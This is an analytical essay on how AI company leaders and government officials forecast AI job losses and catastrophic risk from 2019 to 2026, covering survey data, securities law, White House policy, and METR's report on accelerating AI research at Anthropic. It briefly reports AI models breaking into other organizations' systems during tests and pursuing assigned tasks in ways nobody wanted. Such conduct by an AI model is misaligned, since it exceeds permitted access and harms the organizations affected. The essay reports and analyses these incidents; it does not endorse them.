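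### The warning about entry-level jobs

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The word "could" and the long window make this much harder to refute than the forecast about code. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, went further that year and said AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers in the U.S." (Bindley, 2026, *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario*). Ford has since hired several hundred engineers, partly because it was unhappy with the quality of its automated work.

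So far the losses look small next to either statement. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 750 American chief financial officers, 44% of whom planned some AI-related job cuts. The researchers estimated that these cuts would eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or 0.4% of the total, and that only about half would be white-collar. If, for illustration, one American job in ten were an entry-level white-collar job, losing half of these evenly over five years would mean about 1.25 million a year, five times the white-collar losses estimated from the survey.

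The pace could be uneven, though, and companies can cut entry-level jobs without layoffs by no longer filling them. IT-Online's *CEOs convert disruption into competitive advantage* (2026) reports that 43% of 415 chief executives planned to give junior hiring lower priority, up from 17% a year earlier. Among companies furthest ahead with AI, however, 24% planned to hire more juniors. Amodei's warning, which covers the period to 2030, has not come true so far.

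At a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in May 2026, Altman said that OpenAI had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" (CommBank, *We try to think out loud*, 2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". He also said he preferred too much openness and "occasionally being wrong" to the alternative.

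He volunteered that he had been wrong, which people who fear being proved wrong rarely do. But this mistake was easy to admit, because the outcome was better than he had predicted and the admission suited a company whose product many people feared. The first half of his verdict is hard to check without a list of the forecasts he had in mind. On jobs, the evidence so far supports him, although he cited no employment figures and said the danger might still be real.

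### Why the tone changed in 2026

Altman was one of several executives who became more optimistic about jobs around this time. Bindley's report, which The Wall Street Journal published on 6 July according to PYMNTS's *Tech CEOs Walk Back Dire AI Job Loss Predictions*, gives other examples. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said there should "in theory" be more jobs in future, in the same season Meta began laying off 8,000 people. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in 2025 that AI would shrink his workforce. By February 2026 he was talking about the jobs it would create, and Amazon denied that AI had caused 16,000 layoffs. Amodei's view changed less; he gave more attention to companies that use AI to do more with the same staff, but wrote in June that "enduring job loss" was still possible.

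Bindley also cites a survey by EY-Parthenon, a consultancy, in which the share of chief executives expecting AI to cause significant cuts in headcount fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. The two figures come from different questions. A January 2026 press release from EY (2026) gives 46%, and then 24% in December 2025, as the share of executives who thought AI investment would reduce headcount. EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026), the source of the 20%, asked 1,200 chief executives how AI would change their workforce strategy over three years. They could choose up to two answers, one of which was "Reducing hiring in certain roles". An executive who expected layoffs might have used both choices for retraining and redesigning jobs.

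Other surveys show how much the answers depend on the question. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* compares expectations with results a year later. Thubron's *99% of executives expect AI to trigger layoffs within two years* reports on a survey by the consultancy Mercer. *KPMG's CEO on why AI safety isn't another Y2K* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on one by the accounting firm KPMG.

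| Survey | What respondents expected or planned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| EY, January 2025 | AI investment will reduce headcount | 46% |
| EY, December 2025 | The same | 24% |
| EY, March to April 2026 | AI will mean less hiring in certain roles (one of up to two answers) | 20% |
| McKinsey, 2025 | AI will reduce headcount | 32% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | AI will reduce headcount in the next year | 39% |
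| Mercer, 2026 | AI will cause at least some cuts within two years | 99% |
| KPMG, October 2026 | Reductions in some areas | 53% |

The fall from 46% to 24% is still large, and the two figures appear comparable. But McKinsey's respondents became more likely to expect cuts, even though 32% had predicted them and only 14% reported any in the following year. In the next EY survey, which Ta Nea's *CEOs* (2026) covered in November, 80% thought AI would affect roles and skills more than the number of employees, but an executive can believe that and also plan layoffs. The surveys therefore don't show that business leaders as a whole stopped expecting job losses.

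David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offered Bindley two explanations for the new tone. Executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected. Or they may have realized that telling people a new product will wreck the economy is "simply bad business".

The EY figures give some support to the first explanation. The 2026 survey was anonymous, and if the earlier ones were too, respondents had no public image to protect, so their answers probably reflect their real expectations. But most respondents buy AI rather than sell it, so the change in their beliefs is weak evidence about Altman's. Some encouraging evidence was also available to sellers. Bindley cites a study in which the companies that invested most in AI increased employment by about 10% more than similar companies that had not adopted it, though companies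 that are growing anyway may have more money to spend on AI.

Other evidence fits the second explanation better. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that AI was the reason employers gave most often for American job cuts in July 2026, for the fifth month running. By then they had blamed it for nearly 113,000 cuts announced that year. That is a small number in a workforce of more than 150 million, but it gave leaders little reason to become more optimistic. Axios also found leaders choosing their words carefully to distinguish changing how people work from replacing them. *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed to polls showing that Americans feel negative about AI and thought it hard to tell whether the industry had changed its forecasts or only its public message.

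In the week of Altman's statement, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale", as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reports. Both companies were looking at the same labour-market statistics, so the split suggests that the figures alone didn't change leaders' minds, and that something else, whether commercial strategy or older convictions, affected what each company said. It doesn't show that either company was insincere, because sincere people can read the same figures differently.

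### GPT-2 and the price of caution

OpenAI learned early that caution can also bring ridicule. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user gave it, and published samples of its output, including a fluent news story about English-speaking unicorns. At first it released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

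When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, headlines described it as an AI too dangerous to release. Some researchers called the announcement a publicity stunt, and others objected that they couldn't check the claims without the full model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

This could be the prevention paradox, but the timing allows a partial test. In August 2019, two researchers who had studied at Brown University published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Anyone could then use it, and no wave of machine-written propaganda followed, so OpenAI's delay can't explain the absence of one that autumn. GPT-2 was probably not good enough to be of much use to propagandists, who could already write or pay people to write. In a Cornell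 University survey, readers rated the credibility of text from the full GPT-2 at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version, so the last step of the release added little.

The fear was better founded for later models. In 2024, OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns, some linked to governments, had used its much stronger systems to write posts and articles, though it saw little sign that this had increased their audience.

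Whether OpenAI was right in 2019 depends on what it knew then. The nine-month delay slowed other researchers somewhat and annoyed them, but even a small chance of serious misuse would have justified that. People who call it a false alarm only because nothing happened are judging the decision by its outcome. Those who complained in February that OpenAI had published too little evidence had a better argument, and they made it before anyone knew the result.

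Critics can use such an episode against later warnings long after people have forgotten the details, as they do with the year 2000 problem (Y2K). In October 2026, the chief executive of KPMG was still explaining why AI safety is not another Y2K, according to the headline of Lichtenberg's article in Fortune.

### What a bold forecast is worth

Company leaders have more to weigh than the fear of ridicule. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work is, in effect, a forecast of the company's revenue. When Altman spoke in May 2026, OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, perhaps at a value of $1 trillion, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). Bold forecasts can also attract engineers who want to work where progress is fastest, and frank talk about danger can attract those who want a careful employer. Customers may buy sooner if they think their competitors are about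 to pull ahead.

Governments give company leaders another reason to choose their words carefully. Maurice Schweitzer, who studies leadership at the Wharton School, told Bindley that plans for data centres and the prospect of regulation gave the industry's new message "a political component". In the interview where he made his code forecast, Amodei also asked for tight controls on chip exports to China and more energy for American data centres. Both requests seem more urgent to someone who believes powerful AI is near. His company also needs good relations with the government. In October 2025 he published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), in which he affirmed the principle of "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" and strongly agreed with recent comments on AI by the American vice president, JD Vance.

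The earlier models of advice can show how such rewards change the calculation. Suppose a leader gains *g* in standing if a forecast comes true and loses *d* if it fails, as the adviser did, but also gains attention worth *v* on the day he makes it. He benefits from making the forecast if its chance of coming true is above

(*d* − *v*) / (*g* + *d*)

If *g* and *d* are both 1 and attention is worth nothing, he needs a 50% chance of success. If attention is worth half as much to him as avoiding the later embarrassment, he needs only 25%. If it is worth as much, he gains on average from any forecast with some chance of success. A founder who is raising money this year may well value attention that highly, but a minister usually will not, because he has no shares to sell.

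Leaders may also be too optimistic because their staff tell them what they want to hear. Bindley cites a survey by the consultancy Emergn in which around 20% of American business leaders said the reports they received made their AI projects look better than they were. Some said staff softened bad news or kept quiet about failures. An executive who repeats such a report in public may sincerely believe it, even if the employee who wrote it was protecting their own reputation.

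### Is alarm a form of marketing?

Critics often say that warnings from AI companies are advertisements. They argue that a product that might eliminate half of all office jobs must be very powerful, so the warning impresses investors and employers. It may also persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Axios accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of "trading in hype and doom".

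The first reply is that frightening people is a strange way to sell to them. If Autor's second explanation is right, companies softened their warnings because they found that the alarm was hurting them. Critics can answer that a warning about jobs may appeal to employers who want to spend less on wages, even though workers dislike it. Such a warning could have worked as marketing in 2025, when AI companies mostly wanted business customers and investors, but backfired a year later, when the public had become hostile.

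A second reply is that some of the alarm came before there was anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. These examples make it hard to believe that companies invented the worry as a sales technique. A company's present statements may still have commercial motives, since a business can repeat a sincere belief more loudly when it helps sales. Investors may also favour founders who really believe in dramatic change, just as brokerage houses could hire stock analysts who were sincerely optimistic.

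Altman answered the charge of "fear mongering" by saying he had seen a real risk and thought people should discuss it. Amodei wrote that he spoke out to give policymakers and businesses the best chance to adapt, and that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom". Both explanations are plausible, but an executive using alarm as marketing would give them too.

Better evidence would come from cases where a leader who believes his warnings would act differently from one who uses them as marketing. A leader who is marketing would probably sound most alarmed when alarm is profitable, tell investors and legislators different things, and avoid warnings that would make customers hesitate. One who believes the danger is real would probably keep warning about it when that costs sales, say the same things in private messages as in speeches, and accept expensive precautions such as delaying a product,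 though a delay can itself earn publicity. It could also help to know whether former employees who have sold their shares still describe the danger as the company does.

OpenAI's retreat on jobs looks partly commercial by the first of these tests, because it came when the public had turned against AI and the company was about to sell shares. But the evidence on employment was also changing, which may also explain the retreat. Anthropic's persistence looks more like conviction, although the company has built its reputation on taking risks seriously and might lose more than OpenAI by changing its position. The marketing theory is more convincing for warnings about jobs, which imply that employers could save money, than for warnings that AI could kill people, which mostly give customers and governments a reason to keep away.

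### Forecasts under US securities law

A publicly traded company has to consider lawsuits as well as ridicule, but American law gives a fair amount of protection to honest forecasts that fail. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win damages over a forward-looking statement, such as a sales forecast, if the company labelled it as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements". These have to name important factors that could make the result different, so a general remark that the future is uncertain does not count. Even if the company gave no adequate warning, investors must prove that the person who made the forecast actually knew it was false.

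Courts also refuse to infer fraud from a bad outcome. In *Denny v. Barber* (1978), the appeal judge Henry Friendly rejected a shareholder's complaint about a bank's loan losses as "fraud by hindsight", because the shareholder had mostly listed later problems and claimed that managers should have disclosed them earlier. Since the 1995 act, investors have had to state specific facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, and the Supreme Court held in *Tellabs* (2007) that such intent must be at least as convincing an explanation of the facts as any innocent one. Judges can therefore dismiss a weak case before a jury hears it, which should spare companies some of the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski found in mock jurors.

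The act's protection has gaps that matter for AI companies. It doesn't cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, or statements by companies that do not yet file public reports. Courts can still protect some of these forecasts under an older doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. In 1993, a federal appeals court used it to reject claims by buyers of bonds that financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus had said that the casino should earn enough to repay them, but it had also explained in detail why it might not. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share offering is not untrue just because it proves wrong, though it can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about how the company formed it.

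These rules penalize dishonesty much more than error, as a good reviewer of the dam official would. They protect a leader most when he says nothing specific, since courts treat vague optimism as sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. He is nearly as safe if he gives a number and adds detailed warnings. The law probably had little effect on Amodei's forecast about code, because he made it at a public event as the head of a private company and promised investors nothing about its earnings.

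A company that wants to list its shares has to describe the main risks to investors in a prospectus. Carrier Management reported in May 2026 that OpenAI planned to file its first draft confidentially, which lets a company keep its documents private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Since leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit and including one rarely does, companies tend to list every risk their lawyers can think of. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus would therefore be weak evidence that the company's leaders expect one. It would be more informative if they described a danger to investors in detail but played it down in interviews.

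Warnings to investors must also be honest about what has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue claims against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet had referred investors to a warning that security failures could hurt its business when, according to the shareholders, it already knew of a serious flaw in its social network. An AI company that told investors its systems might act outside their instructions, when they already had, could face a similar complaint.

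The risk disclosures in companies' annual reports cover harm to other people only where it would affect the company or its shareholders. In its 2018 annual report, Microsoft warned that AI algorithms may be flawed and that this could damage its brand. A risk that would fall entirely on people who own no Microsoft shares and cannot sue or boycott the company might never appear in these disclosures.

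## Public officials on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, gave a speech to the Royal Society a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Then he added, "I don't want to be alarmist." He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the danger right now and that some experts thought it would never arise, but that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act anyway.

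This argument follows the earlier rule for when a warning is worth giving. It is also very hard to prove wrong. Sunak gave no probability and no date, so "unlikely" could have meant one chance in ten or one in ten thousand. He can defend his statement whether or not AI ever escapes control, because he mentioned the risk and called it unlikely. Still, the disclaimer usefully told the public that no household had to do anything that week.

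Sunak's spending doesn't reveal what he believed either. He said the government had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, and he announced an institute to test new models. If we value each of about 68 million British lives at £2 million (an illustrative figure), spending £100 million is justified if it lowers the chance of everyone in Britain dying by at least one in 1.4 million. Someone who thought the danger extremely remote could therefore have approved the same spending. Sunak also expected safe AI to bring Britain jobs and investment, which is a reason to spend the money whatever the risk.

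He came close to describing the reputational incentive himself when he said it would be easy to ignore the problem because "the risks of political failure are too great". But he was presenting himself as a leader who would resist that temptation, so the remark is not evidence that he felt it.

Sunak's reassurance covered only the present, and by 2026 it was out of date. That July, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the models' safeguards. These incidents were far less serious than humanity losing control of AI, but they made it less odd that a prime minister had raised the subject.

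Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence about extinction a month before Sunak did. In May 2025 she made a much riskier claim. She told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". That November a group of scientists asked her to withdraw the claim, which they traced to statements by the heads of AI companies. By late 2026 it looked better than the scientists had expected in at least one field, mathematics, where Mother Jones described the leading models as superhuman. In other fields, "approach human reasoning" is too vague to test. If she was relying on the executives' statements, her forecast added no evidence to theirs.

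### "Doomer narratives were wrong"

American officials were soon saying nearly the opposite. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Goldman (2025) reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* that talk of AGI had gone out of fashion there. Altman had written in January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term unhelpful.

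David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on social media that month that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the whole post. The post contains at least seven claims, and some have held up much better than others.

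| What Sacks claimed in August 2025 | The position in late 2026 | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| No model is improving itself and leaving the rest behind | AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but no company is known to have escaped its rivals | True in 2025, less reassuring now |
| Leading models perform about equally and keep overtaking each other | Several companies still compete, but outsiders can't compare their unreleased models | Mostly, for public models |
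| Models are becoming specialized | Leading models have become very strong at mathematics, physics and hacking | Mostly not |
| Five big American companies compete, so nobody has a monopoly | No single company has taken over | Yes |
| Open models offer 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost | The answer depends on the task and the measure | Too vague to score |
| Models are "at zero" in setting their own objectives, and people must prompt and check them | Models have gone beyond their assigned tasks in tests, but they still mostly assist people | First half doubtful, second half mostly yes |
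| Predictions of mass job loss are overhyped | Measured losses are still a small share of all jobs | Yes, so far |

How to read the sixth row depends on what counts as an objective. The models that broke into other systems had a task from their developers and found a way to pursue it that nobody wanted. They showed more initiative than "zero" implies, but they did not choose their own purpose.

Most of Sacks's observations about the market were reasonable, but they gave little support to his headline. The close race between companies in August 2025 counted against anyone who had expected a rapid takeoff by that summer, but it was only weak evidence about later years. Suppose someone gave a rapid takeoff by 2030 a 20% chance. Companies would very probably have been neck and neck that August in either case, say with a probability of 90% if a takeoff was coming and 98% if it wasn't. Seeing them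 neck and neck should then lower the 20% only to about 19%.

Sacks partly conceded this. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, and he repeated near the end that there was no guarantee. But if the situation could still change, nobody could yet know that the warnings "were wrong", only that they had not come true so far. The caveat protects Sacks if his reassuring headline turns out to be mistaken, though we can't tell from the wording whether he intended that or was just being careful in the body of a long post.

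On a podcast in May 2025 he had called loss of control and widespread job loss "legitimate things to worry about", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article on a partisan site that admires him. But he complained that companies exaggerated the dangers beyond any evidence, and he suspected Anthropic of having an agenda.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, put the point more strongly at about the same time. He called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Whether he was right depends on what "imminent" means. GPT-5 was decent evidence against AGI within six months, but one disappointing model couldn't rule it out within five years, a period that is far from over. Governments need years to write laws and train inspectors, so the longer period is the one that matters for policy. Readers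 who took Krishnan at his word would have used evidence about the next six months to draw a conclusion about the next five years.

### American policy in 2026

In January 2026, Sacks warned that pessimism about AI could make the United States lose its race with China. Fortune (2026) reports that he cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI was more beneficial than harmful.

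Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Officials knew about it in February, and by its release in April they were worried about power plants, banks and other critical systems, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*, which cites reporting by Politico. They had spent months on an executive order that would have set up a voluntary government review of new models before public release. One official said all the companies had agreed to take part.

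Trump dropped the order in May. Sacks had talked him out of it in a last-minute phone call, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later persuaded him to sign a more limited version.

In June the government went much further than the order had proposed. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it shut everyone out, after what it described as about 90 minutes' notice, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The ban came ten months after the post about doomers. It doesn't contradict what Sacks had written, because the government was worried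 about hacking rather than a runaway superintelligence, but it does show how quickly an administration that wanted to leave the industry alone came to treat particular models as a threat to national security.

Officials dismissed warnings about AI more forcefully in September, after two former Anthropic researchers publicly warned of a threat to human survival and Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He had already called warnings about unregulated AI a hoax. Sacks said "this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He thought that politicians had a reason to amplify fear before an election, that the risks were manageable, and that companies that couldn't control their products should stop making them.

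About two weeks after Trump's remark, the Associated Press reported that he and the heads of six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It was voluntary, and no court could enforce it. Trump's signature is weak evidence of his views or motives, because a president would have signed such an accord whether he thought the danger was small and wanted to calm people down, privately took the danger seriously but did not want to create a regulator, or mainly wanted something to point to if an AI system caused a disaster.

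By November the federal centre that tests AI models had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" as another word for AI in general, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, so the new name may not mean that officials had accepted the idea Sacks once ridiculed. In a more practical change, the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is supposed to be independent. If its staff start to worry about how the White House will react to their findings, the public will learn less from what they publish.

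Sacks, who had given up his White House post that spring but still advised the president, had also changed how he talked about AI. In 2025 he attributed talk of a godlike superintelligence to doomers. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, he predicted that they would set up a federal department to approve AI models and use it for censorship. He said this would be far more powerful than earlier censorship "because we're talking about superintelligence here". His policy had stayed the same, but he now described the technology as much more powerful. That could be opportunism, but it also fits his 2025 claim that the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power.

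### Whether anyone admitted a mistake

In July 2026, about a month after Krishnan left the White House, the host of the podcast *Law, disrupted* asked him whether the administration had flip-flopped on regulation. Krishnan rejected the description, saying that the administration's 2025 AI plan had discussed risks and that officials had held many conversations about them "behind closed doors". In his view, a government can oppose licences and red tape and still want a few days to protect a water treatment plant from a new hacking tool.

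He has a point, because those two positions are compatible. But his answer addressed regulation, not his earlier claim that imminent AGI had been proven wrong, which is the claim that events could prove false.

Neither he nor Sacks appears to have withdrawn what he said in 2025. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* mentions a "mea culpa" that Sacks posted after Elon Musk replied to him, but Sacks seems to have been apologizing for the post's length. Trump revived a weaker form of an order he had scrapped, but changing a policy isn't the same as admitting that the first decision was wrong.

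So we can't measure how much an admission would have hurt them, but silence has apparently done them little harm. Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology, and in May he still had enough influence to stop an executive order by telephone. Krishnan returned to private life, and nothing connects his departure with his forecast. Dorison's experiments suggest one reason to keep quiet, since observers tend to trust people who stick to a course even when it is failing. A simpler explanation is that both men still think they were right. By most definitions, AGI had not arrived by the end of 2026, and Sacks can say that five companies are still competing.

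### Have people who warn about AI cried wolf?

Officials who play down the danger of AI often say that those who warn of it have been wrong before. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, makes the most careful version of this charge. He wrote in The New York Times in September 2025 that AGI by 2027 now looked unlikely, and argued in March 2026 that some people had discredited themselves by predicting early dates.

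The charge assumes that people raised earlier alarms that proved false. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, reviewing the dispute in 2025, asked whether people had really raised the alarms that critics remember. It's a good question, because an alarm is false only if the event it predicted didn't happen when it was supposed to. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, but he didn't say when. The experts' statement that Sunak quoted gave no date either. OpenAI did worry about a particular system, GPT-2, in 2019, but it feared spam and fake news rather than a global catastrophe.

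A person who warned of a great war in 1906 would have looked foolish in 1911, though war came in 1914. Defenders of AI warnings like such comparisons, and they are right that a few quiet years prove little. But such examples are easy to find afterwards, because we remember the warnings that came before real wars and forget the others.

The absence of a catastrophe since 2023 does not refute Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Suppose the chance is 15%, spread evenly over twenty years. The risk would then be about 0.8% a year, and the chance of getting through the first three years would be nearly 98%. If the risk grows as AI improves, the early years are even weaker evidence against his estimate.

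The problem with this defence is that an undated warning can never become a false alarm, which makes it a hedge. Marcus is entitled to ask people who give such warnings what would change their minds. They could say so in advance, as Tetlock and Mellers proposed, for example by naming the share of AI research that AI should have taken over by a given year if they are right.

Critics have track records too. In 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and AI systems have improved greatly since then. But he was writing about the limits of making models bigger, and companies have also found other ways to improve them. In 2025 he estimated that AGI was eight to fifteen years away. A government that needs ten years to prepare would have to start now whether it expects AGI in 2028 or 2035.

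In interviews that MIT Technology Review published in December 2025, some people who warn about AI risk worried that they would lose credibility if the early predicted dates passed and nothing happened. The fear of being proved wrong thus gives an adviser who doubts the danger a reason to write "this could change", and a researcher who believes in it a reason to choose a later date or none at all. Studies of tornadoes and floods have produced mixed evidence on whether false alarms make people stop listening, so the researcher may be worrying about her audience more than she needs to.

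### AI 2027 and METR's report on Anthropic

The AI Futures Project did give dates. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues there published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but estimated that measurable progress had been very roughly 65% as fast as in the story. At that speed, a milestone the story set for spring 2027, 24 months after publication, would take about 37 months and arrive in spring 2028.

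The authors graded their own work, and the overall figure depends on how they weighed different kinds of quantities. But they had published enough detail for outsiders to check them, and they gave themselves an unflattering grade. None of the officials above has done anything similar.

On 5 November 2026, METR published evidence that the speed was not constant. A constant speed of 65% would have been good news for anyone who fears the outcome. Four METR researchers had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that much of the increase probably came from using AI to do the research.

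The estimate is rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. A year's work at Anthropic would then yield between 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It also found no obvious bottleneck ahead, though new information had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

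Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the cuts made the work harder to verify. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to speed up. METR takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. During the project, one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down.

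Improvement on well-specified tasks may also not carry over to the rest of research. METR itself said that AI could not yet contribute very significantly, without human help, to the most important parts of training a model. Later in the month, OpenAI published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Either the two companies differ a good deal, or at least one of the measurements is misleading.

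Several prominent people nevertheless became much more alarmed. Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", which implies he had come to expect it later. Thezvi put the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Measured progress in 2025 ran behind the story, but the two comparisons cover different quantities and years, so they can both be true. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence, taken naively, pointed to extreme superintelligence within a year.

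Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI, and adds that Christiano and Cotra are married, so their opinions may not be independent. Unlike most warnings about AI, this one has a deadline, so anyone can check in May 2027 whether either event happened. But "a reasonable chance" is vague, and a numerical probability would have given him some protection if nothing happens.

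According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, another well-known researcher on AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If METR's estimate is right, both underestimated the acceleration, which is evidence against the claim that people in this field always exaggerate.

### Evidence that would reveal a motive

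None of the public statements above shows why the speaker made it. When Sacks says that Anthropic exaggerates dangers to win favourable regulation, he is guessing at Amodei's motive. His critics are also guessing if they attribute his views to his financial ties to a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI.

The best evidence of reputational fear would be a record of an official giving one estimate in private and another in public, and explaining the difference by what people would say if the event did or didn't happen. Neustadt and Fineberg found something close to this in the swine flu programme. No comparable study of decisions about AI exists yet.

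The leaks are suggestive but not conclusive. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) reports that while Trump was calling the warnings a hoax, senior members of his administration were meeting almost daily to plan possible safeguards. The Wall Street Journal described a "quiet freakout" among his aides. But this shows a disagreement within the government, not one person saying two different things. Most of the aides who talked to reporters did so anonymously, probably because they were afraid of angering the president, and they would have had that fear however sure they were about AI.

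Krishnan's remark about closed doors comes slightly closer to showing that an official hid his real view, because he was describing his own conversations. But officials routinely discuss security threats in private, and he said the published plan also covered the risks. To show that he hid his view, we would need to know what he said in those conversations about how soon AGI might come.

The clearest gap between private knowledge and public statements in this period comes from a company, Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". The gap doesn't point to fear of being proved wrong. McCandlish's reasons for the cuts to METR's report,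 commercial secrecy and not wanting to help others go faster, could explain it just as well, as could a wish to avoid frightening investors shortly before the company listed its shares. A difference between private and public statements is therefore evidence of that fear only if there is also some record of the reason for it.

Such records may take a long time to become public. People can start to request an American president's papers five years after he leaves office, which for Trump would normally mean 2034. British government files usually reach the National Archives after about twenty years, so Sunak's would arrive around 2043. A congressional subpoena, a public inquiry or an indiscreet memoir could make documents public sooner. Emails and minutes from the time would be better evidence than memoirs, which hindsight bias can distort.

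## Rules that change the cost of being wrong in AI governance

Even without knowing why leaders speak as they do, governments and companies can change the consequences leaders face for being wrong. Some AI governance rules let a company take precautions without predicting harm. Others set its response in advance or protect employees who report a danger.

### Acting without a forecast of harm

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these safeguards made the model harder to steal and harder to use for catastrophic harm, such as making biological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that the model could help anyone cause such harm. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, the company could not rule out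 that Opus 4 had passed its danger threshold.

OpenAI used the same standard on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. It halted internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the rest more closely.

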